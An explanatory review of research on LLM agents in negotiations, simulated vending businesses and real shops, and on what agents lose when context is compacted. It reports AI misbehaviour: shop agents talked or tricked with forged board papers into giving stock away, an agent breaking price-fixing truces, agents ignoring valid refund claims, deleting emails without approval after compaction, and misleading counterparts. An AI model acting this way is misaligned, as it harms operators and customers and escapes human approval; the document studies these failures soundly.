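In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker and colleagues put five agents through 20 negotiations in a row, each over a different project. One project is a permit for freight depots on the streets of Chicago. The parties include a logistics company, the city's transport department, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately scores every deal out of 100 and receives a fixed payoff if the talks fail. The aviation board is the saboteur. Its payoff from failure is higher than its score for any deal, and it is prompted to hide this.

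In each round, one party proposes a complete deal and the others vote. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer, and the talks fail after 15 rounds without a deal. Only 7 to 10 of the 1,024 possible deals are good enough for all four honest parties. To block one of these, the saboteur needs an honest party to vote against it too, because a deal survives a single rejection.

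The game builds on *LLM-Deliberation* (2023), in which each negotiation stood alone. Here the agents carry one thing from game to game, a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties. All scores start at 0.5 and change only after a game, when the agent reads the full transcript. The experiment therefore tests what agents learn between games, and says less about whether they grow suspicious during one. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of forming the scores:

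- **Beta reputation.** The model counts each party's positive acts, such as accepting an offer that meets its own stated conditions, and negative ones, such as inventing a new objection once the others have met the old one. A program then computes the score as (p + 1) / (p + n + 2), where p and n are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Each game with any evidence adds one unit in total, and older evidence loses 10% of its weight after every game. A party with three good acts and one bad one in the first game gets 1.75 / 3, or 0.58.
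- **Rubric.** The model calculates five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party helped to sink a deal that failed by one vote, and combines them using weights it chooses. The new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest rating.
- **Free-form.** The model rates each party by criteria of its own and updates the score with the same formula. A score of 0.5 followed by a rating of 0.1 becomes 0.38.

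An agent counts as detecting the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than each of the other three parties, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the main setting, which had two honest hard bargainers and two pragmatic agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast detected the saboteur in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and method.

However, an agent can rank a party last without distrusting it. When Grok used its own criteria and had no advice on using the scores, it scored the saboteur at about 0.62, above the neutral starting point. Some hard bargainers treated steady rejection as a sign of reliability. The detection rates therefore overstate how often agents concluded that the saboteur was hostile.

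### Accurate scores and few extra deals

In the main setting, Gemini reached a deal in 47.0% of games without trust scores, and Grok in 41.5%. With scores but no advice on using them, the two models reached deals in 41.0–53.0% of games, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Sarker and colleagues then added guidance. It told agents that an acceptable deal from trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and that waiting for a persistent blocker could cost more than settling without it. To separate better use of the scores from better scores, they also ran a replay, in which Grok received the guidance together with the scores it had formed earlier without it. These are Grok's agreement rates in a second setting, with one hard bargainer and three pragmatic agents:

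| Method | Scores only | Same scores with guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points |

The researchers define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, given the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. The differences in the table are minimum estimates of this gap, since better instructions might raise agreement further. In the main setting, the same replay raised Grok's agreement by only 3.5 to 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not run the replay for Gemini, but adding guidance changed its agreement by between −3.5 and 4.0 points across both settings.

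Two controls test whether the guidance works by itself. In the second setting, Grok reached a deal in 49.0% of games with every score fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5% with scores drawn at random before each game. Neither rate differed significantly from the 45.5% it reached without scores or guidance. All three replays did better than both controls, so the content of the scores matters.

Still, the largest figures overstate the effect, because they compare the replays with Grok's two lowest rates with scores alone, which were below its rate with no scores. With replays, Grok's rate was 16.0 to 20.5 points higher than with no scores, and only 6.0 to 10.5 points higher than with random scores.

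The voting records show that in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, and up to 48% of Grok's, a deal good enough for every honest party failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually detected the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Some agents mistakenly reasoned that the deal would fail however they voted because the saboteur would reject it, when their acceptance could have passed it.

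Distrust did make agents less likely to accept a deal from the other party, even when the deal was worth more to them than no deal. This caution is sensible against a swindler, but it could help a saboteur, who gains from every rejection.

Better detection didn't necessarily lead to more deals. When Sarker and colleagues started Grok's trust scores at 0.1 instead of 0.9, Grok detected the saboteur 14.1 percentage points more often. The share of games in which it reached a deal fell from 53.5% to 51.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

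The prompts explain part of the failure. Hard bargainers had instructions to reject deals that barely beat their no-deal payoff, and to settle for one only with strong evidence that the others had given all they could, so an agent that held out was partly following those instructions. The saboteur did little damage to some other models. With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached deals in 94.5% and 95.5% of games without trust scores, which left little room for the scores to help.

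The saboteur obstructs deals and takes no money, whereas a supplier that overcharges needs its customer to agree. An agent can resist a saboteur by settling with the other parties, but it has to refuse an overcharging supplier, so the advice that helped Grok could cost a drinks buyer money. *AREG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim, 2026) proposes a game closer to the supplier's case, in which one model tries over many turns to persuade another to give it money, and the other loses whatever the first gains.

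### Knowing what the other side wants

Sarker's agents had to judge the other parties from their behaviour. Cosentino and colleagues mostly removed that step by telling agents what the other side wanted. In their simulated car sales, a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. A program draws each side's priorities at random. An informed agent receives a list that ranks the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible, and advice never to concede something the other side values without getting something in return.

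The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition, with Qwen3-235B on both sides. A result of 0 is as bad as walking away, and 1 is the best possible deal for that side:

| Who received the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The seller's loss from having the list could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain of 0.069 is too large for that. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount, 0.070, when only the seller had the list.

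To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues had another model extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% or more of the informed agents' stated beliefs were correct. Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. When an agent made a concession, the same offer usually didn't improve its terms on its own priorities, and sometimes worsened them. If only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

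In the final contracts, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept theirs, with an average difference of less than $1,000. For sedans, the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. A hostile counterparty could exploit this by opening with an extreme price.

The researchers then required both agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming one term to concede and one to demand in return. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to efficient ones, in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. In one example, a buyer offers a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller answers by offering to include accessories if the allowance goes back to $5,000. Each plan is a reasonable exchange,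 but the second undoes the first. Since both agents had to plan this way, the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would help one agent against an opponent that didn't.

Guidance may have helped Grok, while similar advice failed here, because Grok's agents mostly needed to change a yes-or-no vote. A car seller has to choose among ten terms, keep track of what it has already traded and respond to an opponent with its own strategy. The models also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

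Neither side was hostile in these sales. Both were instructed in the prompt to treat making a deal as important and to prefer any deal above the worst possible contract to no deal, so a seller that gave away a warranty to finish the sale may have been following instructions.

### Believing false claims without losing money

How much an agent trusts a dishonest opponent does not always predict how much it loses. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had each of five models bargain over groceries with a copy of itself. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range.

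GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the informed agent was and how credulous the uninformed one was, both from 0 to 4. A credulity of 0 means ignoring the other side's claims, and 4 means trusting them fully even against one's own interest. Informed agents averaged 1.01 to 1.26 for honesty, meaning they usually misled without lying outright. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Uninformed agents averaged 2.25 to 2.69 for credulity, slightly above the midpoint.

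Yet the uninformed agents received 58–70% of the gains from trade, although bargaining theory predicts an advantage for the informed side. Their ignorance led them to open with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations. The informed agents opened more softly and conceded more than they did when both sides had full information. A credulity score is therefore a poor measure of exploitation unless the researchers also report how the gains were split.

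Miceli-Barone and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as a buyer or as a seller made it bargain better but less honestly. Training did not make buyers more suspicious, and when neither side knew the other's limit, it made them slightly more credulous, by 0.11 points. This increase recurred across about ten training runs. When the same model trained in both roles, its buyers also became more credulous, by 0.15 to 0.16 points, even though its sellers became less honest.

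One of the trained sellers did exploit its opponent, selling to an untrained buyer at an average price above the buyer's limit, the most the item was worth to it. Because the price is the midpoint of the two offers, the buyer must have been bidding above that limit. The buyer could have avoided the loss without judging the seller, by comparing its bid with the limit given in its prompt. The buyer was an 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning turned off, and a stronger model might make the comparison.

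These agents had no memory of earlier deals, so they could not become more careful after a bad one. The experiment measures how vulnerable a buyer is at the start. Measuring whether buyers adapt would require repeated sales to the same buyer.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026) measures vulnerability against the Nash equilibrium in auctions, markets and public goods games where that equilibrium can be calculated. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, two bidders in a sealed-bid auction each value an item somewhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and the winner pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. A bidder who values the item at $80 should therefore bid $40, which wins 80% of the time for an average profit of $32. Bidding $60 would always win but make only $20, which is $12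 less per auction on average.

The paper compared models' results with equilibrium predictions and had the models play rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and were vulnerable to strategic pressure and to anchoring, in which an early number pulls later offers towards it. The results against adversarial opponents are more relevant to exploitation than the distance from equilibrium, because the uninformed grocery traders also departed from theory and did well. But even a large average loss to an adversary does not show whether the agent conceded less in the tenth game than in the first.

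### Wanting to close the deal

An agent may recognise a bad offer and accept it anyway because it treats agreement as success. Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, looked at sellers pricing packages of options for a Mercedes car. The prompt said that the goal was profit and allowed up to five rounds, but it did not reveal what the simulated buyer would pay. The models rarely used more than one round:

| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit |
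|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that starts high and gradually concedes | 72.7% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |

A longer prompt with more explanation made DeepSeek close even more deals, but its profit fell to $4,143. Lei attributes the results to a bias towards immediate agreement.

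A simpler explanation for DeepSeek's result is that it may have assumed customers wouldn't pay more than list price. If every option is equally likely to appear, the average package has a list price of about $13,700 and costs the seller half that, so selling at list price would earn about $6,850 per deal. DeepSeek earned $6,816. The simple rule started at 2.2 times list price, and many customers turned out to be willing to pay more than list price. Eagerness to close explains Kimi's profit better than DeepSeek's, since Kimi's profit implies an average discount of about 17%, though no buyer had yet asked for one.

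Accepting a deal that is worse than no deal is clearer evidence. In Sarker and colleagues' game, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of those deals a party accepted less than its no-deal payoff. With reasoning, the share was 14.7%. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models negotiated supply contracts with one another. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagship models.

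This improvement could come from better arithmetic as easily as from a weaker tendency to agree. Liang and Xu's prompts gave the models their payoff formulas, so a capable model could calculate that a contract would lose money. A drinks buyer that doesn't know the market price can't calculate this, and its supplier has no reason to help.

### Telling the three failures apart

An agent that keeps losing in a negotiation may have failed to recognise the hostile party, failed to use what it knew, or put too much weight on reaching a deal. Sarker and colleagues' replay is the best existing way to isolate a failure to use knowledge, because it changes the advice while holding the scores constant. It cannot isolate too much weight on reaching a deal, because an honest party in that game usually did best by agreeing. Cosentino's lists isolate recognition by supplying the relevant knowledge, but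 the instruction to make a deal leaves the reason for the concessions unclear.

A better test would combine the replay with an opponent that profits from agreement. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases from a supplier that invents excuses for charging $1.50 a can, while a second supplier always sells the same can for $1.20. Each purchase from the first supplier then wastes 30 cents a can. The agent should also meet an honest supplier that charges $1.10, so that refusing everyone costs money too. Researchers could make one change at a time and see which one stops the losses:

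| Change | What it would suggest if the agent stops overpaying |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent truthfully that the first supplier is lying | It had not recognised the supplier as hostile |
| Keep its own trust scores but explain how to use them | It had recognised the supplier but not acted on it |
| Keep its scores and tell it that leaving without a deal is a success | It had put agreement ahead of money |

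The second and third changes also need versions with random scores. If an agent stops overpaying even when the scores are random, it is responding to the wording of its instructions, regardless of how it assessed the supplier.

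## Agents running shops, real and simulated

An agent that runs a shop deals with the same customers and suppliers for weeks or months, so it has many chances to notice that someone keeps taking advantage of it. The results are harder to interpret than those of negotiation experiments because nobody controls the customers and the people in charge often change several things at once.

### Ending the discounts and bringing them back

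In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, which posed as a wholesaler.

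Customers talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When the cubes became popular in the office, the agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Its largest loss came from buying a large batch of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

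One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

The agent seemed to recognize the problem, change its strategy and then relapse, but the recognition is doubtful because the agent may simply have agreed with whoever wrote to it last. Such an agent would accept a criticism of discounts on Monday and a request for one on Wednesday without ever weighing its losses.

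Anthropic offers several explanations. It speculates that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The agent also had poor tools, with no system for tracking its dealings with each customer. And the shop's full history was too long for the context window, so the agent depended on its notes.

Anthropic did not test these explanations separately, though they predict different behavior. Reminding the agent of its own announcement would have stopped the discounts if it had forgotten the announcement, but not if helpfulness was the cause. If the agent couldn't see how much the discounts were costing, a running total might have been enough to stop them.

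The agent refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. It also made business mistakes that weren't concessions to customers. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Passing up an $85 profit shows poor commercial judgement in general, which may also explain some of its discounts.

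Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even though staff often stepped in to help.

### Records, checks and a manager

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, ran the shop with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent received software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of a newly requested product before quoting them. It could also create payment links to charge customers before ordering anything.

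Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager. The manager set sales targets, required reports from the shopkeeper and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, it said that it had to approve every financial decision and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%.

The business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the manager's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each giving up the whole price of an item. A shop that gave 100 discounts of $2.50 and 10 refunds of $10, for example, would give up $350, the same amount as with 20 discounts and 30 refunds. Anthropic reports the changes without the underlying totals, so it is unclear whether the manager reduced the shop's concessions or only changed their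 form.

The manager was a weak safeguard in any case. It turned down more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the manager and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, and that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised quoted prices and lengthened delivery estimates, making both more realistic. A check like this works even if the agent doesn't notice that it is being exploited, so the better results are not evidence that the agent became better at recognizing exploitation.

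They are also weak evidence for the effect of any single change, because the models, tools and instructions all improved during the same months, and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up with no clear division between the phases. The shop also expanded to New York and London, and a third agent began selling custom merchandise, much of it at a decent profit.

The customers also changed, as Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. If they had at first asked for 500 discounts and received 250, and later asked for 100 and received 50, the number of discounts would have fallen by 80% even though the agent still granted half of the requests. To measure a change in the agent, researchers would need to compare the share of requests it granted, preferably by putting the same requests to the old and new versions.

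Some employees then tried other tricks, such as buying gold bars below the market price. When the shop held a vote to name the manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent believed it. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. The agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to step in. An agent that had learned to refuse discounts could still fall for this trick, because it didn't involve a request for a discount.

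### Forged board papers in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let Joanna Stern and her colleagues at The Wall Street Journal try the shop. They tested versions from both phases over three weeks for *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another journalist then cited a fake company rule to demand that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

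If the agent resisted for most of those 140 messages, the growing context eventually weakened its resistance. That context included its earlier refusals, but also Long's arguments and whatever the agent had already conceded. An agent can therefore adapt within an episode and become easier to exploit than it was at the start.

A week later, the Journal switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the manager. The manager ended the free promotion, and for a while the shopkeeper rejected price cuts and special orders. Then Long returned with a document forged to show that the business existed to bring fun to the newsroom, and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed this on to the manager, the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

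Long had already beaten the first version, but the second used a different model, and The Wall Street Journal does not report whether it had any record of Long's earlier behaviour. This may therefore not be a failure to learn from a known exploiter.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. A simpler possible explanation is that it accepted the forged papers without checking them and gave away the stock because it believed its board had banned sales for profit. It could have done this even if it remembered everything. Anthropic also told the newspaper that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers to Claude users, so the result may overstate how easily an ordinary Claude agent would have given in.

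### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

Project Vend mostly tested dealings with customers. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, adds suppliers that try to cheat. The agent begins with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 for its machine and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. It finds wholesalers by searching a simulated internet and bargains with them by email. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, some of them quote unreasonable prices, and others use bait-and-switch, making one offer and then substituting a worse one. The agent cannot reverse payments, and even honest suppliers can deliver late or fail.

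The agent also loses earlier parts of the run from its context, because the software trims the context at about 69,000 tokens and a full run produces 60 to 100 million. An agent that discovers in February that a supplier is dishonest will lose the original emails long before December and must rely on its notes to avoid that supplier.

The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with $11,181.87. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times as much.

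The balance shows how well an agent ran the whole business, but it cannot show whether the agent adapted to a particular supplier. Suppose two agents sell cans at $2.50 each:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cans bought at $1.50 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Cans bought at $1.00 | 0 | 6,400 |
| Lost to overcharging | $5,000 | $200 |
| Profit before fees | $10,000 | $10,000 |

An agent's final balance doesn't show whether it resisted being overcharged. One agent could overpay a supplier all year but keep its vending machine full, while another could leave the expensive supplier early but often let its machine run empty. Both could end with the same balance, although only the second stopped the overcharging. A third might do well because it never met a dishonest supplier. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to list each agent's payments to each supplier in order, with the prices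 the agent had seen by the time of each payment.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) comes closer to this by counting money sent to fraudulent wholesalers. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, sent them roughly thirty times as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". It also negotiated worse, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. A newer model can therefore be much easier to exploit than an older one. But these totals don't distinguish one large payment from many smaller ones, and only repeated payments would show that the agent kept paying after it had evidence of the fraud.

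Andon Labs suspects that memory was part of the problem. At the maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. This filled its context faster and led to more than twice as many compactions, which shorten the context to make room. Opus 4.8 also kept disorganized notes. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping files, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

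Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting from maximum to high, which supports this explanation. But it still did worse than Opus 4.7, even though the two models then wrote similar amounts of reasoning. Differences in training may explain the remaining gap. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without a component used for Opus 4.7 that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, because that component had contributed to misbehaviour. The settings were also compared only by final balance, which does not show whether Opus 4.8 paid less to fraudulent suppliers when its context lasted longer.

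### Broken agreements between rival agents

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they all had human pseudonyms. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some press reports mistakenly give Opus 5's result in this competition as $11,182, which is what it earned when running alone.

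Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one deal. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If 90 customers each buy one bottle at $2.15 and split evenly among the agents, each agent makes $19.50 in profit. If all 90 buy from the agent charging $2.14, that agent makes $57.60 and the others make nothing.

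Opus 5 broke truces most often, with 11 broken across all runs, compared with two by the GPT model and one by Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The article does not report whether the betrayed rivals retaliated, refused later proposals or agreed to new ones, so the count is evidence of how Opus 5 behaved but little evidence of whether its rivals learned.

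The count is also too small to settle the matter by itself. Opus 5 had two rivals in each of six runs, or 12 pairings. If each broken truce involved one rival, every betrayal could have been that rival's first in the run. But one rival could equally have trusted Opus 5 again several times.

Price changes alone would not show learning either. A rival that answers $2.14 with $2.13 may be punishing a betrayal or just trying to win back customers. The rival would show clearer evidence of learning if it refused the same agent's next proposal but still accepted one from another agent. Complaining would have achieved nothing, because the simulation's management answered every report with the same automatic message and never intervened.

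An earlier Arena test provides better evidence that a model can recognise a breach. Opus 4.8 often threatened competitors with a price war if they abandoned an agreed price. In one message, it said that it and a partner had far deeper reserves than the competitor, asked the competitor to restore its "benchmark prices" and promised to keep its own prices steady in return. It had noticed which competitor was breaking the agreement and made its own behaviour depend on what that competitor did next. The same model had paid fraudulent suppliers, possibly because an inflated wholesale price is harder to spot than a broken price agreement.

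Agents can also avoid betrayal without learning anything about their rivals. In the five Arena runs in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Rivals therefore had no price-fixing agreement with GPT-5.5 to break, but its refusals don't show that it had judged any of them untrustworthy, since a model that always refuses would turn down trustworthy rivals too.

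Some later models were far less generous to customers than the agent in Project Vend, as their handling of refunds shows. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Customers could hardly talk such an agent into a refund they weren't owed, but it also refused valid claims.

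The models also sometimes knew they were in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Such a model might be careless about losses it considers unreal. It might also expect the designers to have planted swindlers, and be more suspicious than it would be in a real shop.

### Real shops in 2026

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager and human staff, in April 2026. The manager initially used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Gemini model, so the shop tests newer models than Project Vend did. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) covers the shop, Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and its vending machines, and lists susceptibility to manipulation among the problems they revealed. Because the list combines these deployments, it does not show that a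 2026 model would still resume a discount policy within days of ending it.

News reports about the shop concern other matters. In August, Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reported that the manager had decided to dismiss an employee. The following month, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Those losses are not evidence of exploitation, because with rent and wages to pay and few sales, the shop would lose money even if its manager never gave a discount.

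## What is kept and lost when the context resets

Suppose the drinks buyer realizes on its fourth order that its supplier is overcharging it. Its context now holds four invoices, a competitor's price list and its own conclusion that it should buy elsewhere. Whether it buys from the same supplier next month depends on what the software around the model does with that text.

### From four invoices to one line of a summary

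When a run ends, the next one starts without the invoices or the conclusion unless there is a copy outside the context. During a long run, the software usually trims or summarises the context instead of clearing it.

Trimming deletes old text and leaves the rest unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests one version that replaces old tool results with a placeholder but keeps the name and details of each call. The drinks buyer would still see that it had placed four orders with this supplier, but not the prices on the invoices. This could be worse than losing everything, because Kwon and colleagues found that models tend to copy earlier attempts regardless of their scores. Seeing four orders without prices might make a fifth more likely.

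Summarising, or compaction, usually works like this:

1. The context reaches a set length.
2. The software asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
3. It discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises the old summary along with everything that has happened since.

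If one summary omits a lesson, later ones will omit it too unless the agent learns it again. Salle and colleagues gave models a programming task with three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

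In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' statements about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task. An agent buying drinks can continue its task with the wrong supplier, so its summary might also omit a conclusion that it should avoid that supplier. However, the coding instructions came from users, and an agent might retain its own conclusions better.

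In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after such a loss. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

A summary can also introduce errors. The model might write that the supplier has agreed to a fair price when the supplier had only promised to look into the matter. The agent then treats the summary as fact (*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026)) and cannot detect the error from the shortened context alone (*Beyond Compaction* (2026)). It could find the error in the original emails if it can still open them and has some reason to look.

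### Four places to keep a lesson

| Carrier | Who decides what it stores | What it can lose | How a false lesson could persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | The agent, usually in the middle of a task | Anything the agent doesn't write down | The agent reads its own mistake as fact and repeats it in new notes |
| A structured record of counterparties | A designer chooses the fields, and software or the agent fills them in | Anything without a field, such as the supplier's excuse | An honest supplier keeps a bad mark after a run of bad luck |
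| The operator's prompt or procedures | The operator | Losses that nobody reports | A price ceiling stays in force after market prices rise |
| Retraining | The developer | Names, dates and other details | The model distrusts suppliers in general, and nobody can find a line to delete |

Free-form notes are the most flexible of these. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, let trading agents write "Insights" for themselves to read in later rounds. But the agent has to work out for itself what caused its losses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed tasks, without telling them what had gone wrong or even that they had failed. The researchers reviewed the lessons stored by two models and found that 24.6% to 53.2% gave the wrong cause, depending on the model, the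 task and the type of memory. Some lessons also left out the conditions under which they applied, as when one agent turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". An agent buying drinks could similarly conclude from one supplier's overcharging that all wholesalers overcharge.

Agents that kept only lessons the researchers had verified as correct went on to solve more of the tasks they had originally failed, but in four of five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. If exploitation works the same way, a buyer might learn to refuse one supplier's trick without getting better at spotting the next. The buyer may do somewhat better than these results suggest, because it can see plainly what went wrong by comparing an invoice with a competitor's price list.

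A wrong note can also lead an agent to collect evidence that supports it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, where a stored mistake affects later behaviour, from error reproduction, where the agent writes the mistake into new memories. Suppose a buyer notes that only one supplier is reliable. If it then buys only from that supplier, it will have no other deliveries to write about. According to *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), free-form lessons often help in cases that really are similar but do harm in cases that only look similar, and broad lessons do more harm than specific ones. Outsiders can also plant notes that outlast the session and steer later purchases (*After the Attacker Leaves*, 2026).

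A structured record gives the agent fewer decisions to make. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, ordinary summaries kept 17% of users' side instructions on average, while a program that extracted the instructions and stored them in a separate list kept over 90%. A list of suppliers, prices and broken promises might survive equally well, as the customer records in Project Vend were meant to, but someone would still have to judge who had cheated.

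A rule is safest in the operator's system prompt, because the software restores that prompt after each compaction. But the agent doesn't always follow a rule that is in its context. After compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction about deleting emails, and the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. A check in the payment software, such as one that blocks any order above $1.20 a can, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

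Retraining is the only one of the four that changes the weights. It could teach a general habit, such as asking for a second quote, that works against suppliers the model has not dealt with before. But it can also teach the wrong habit. The buyers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to maximise profit bargained better but became no more suspicious.

### Learning what to write down

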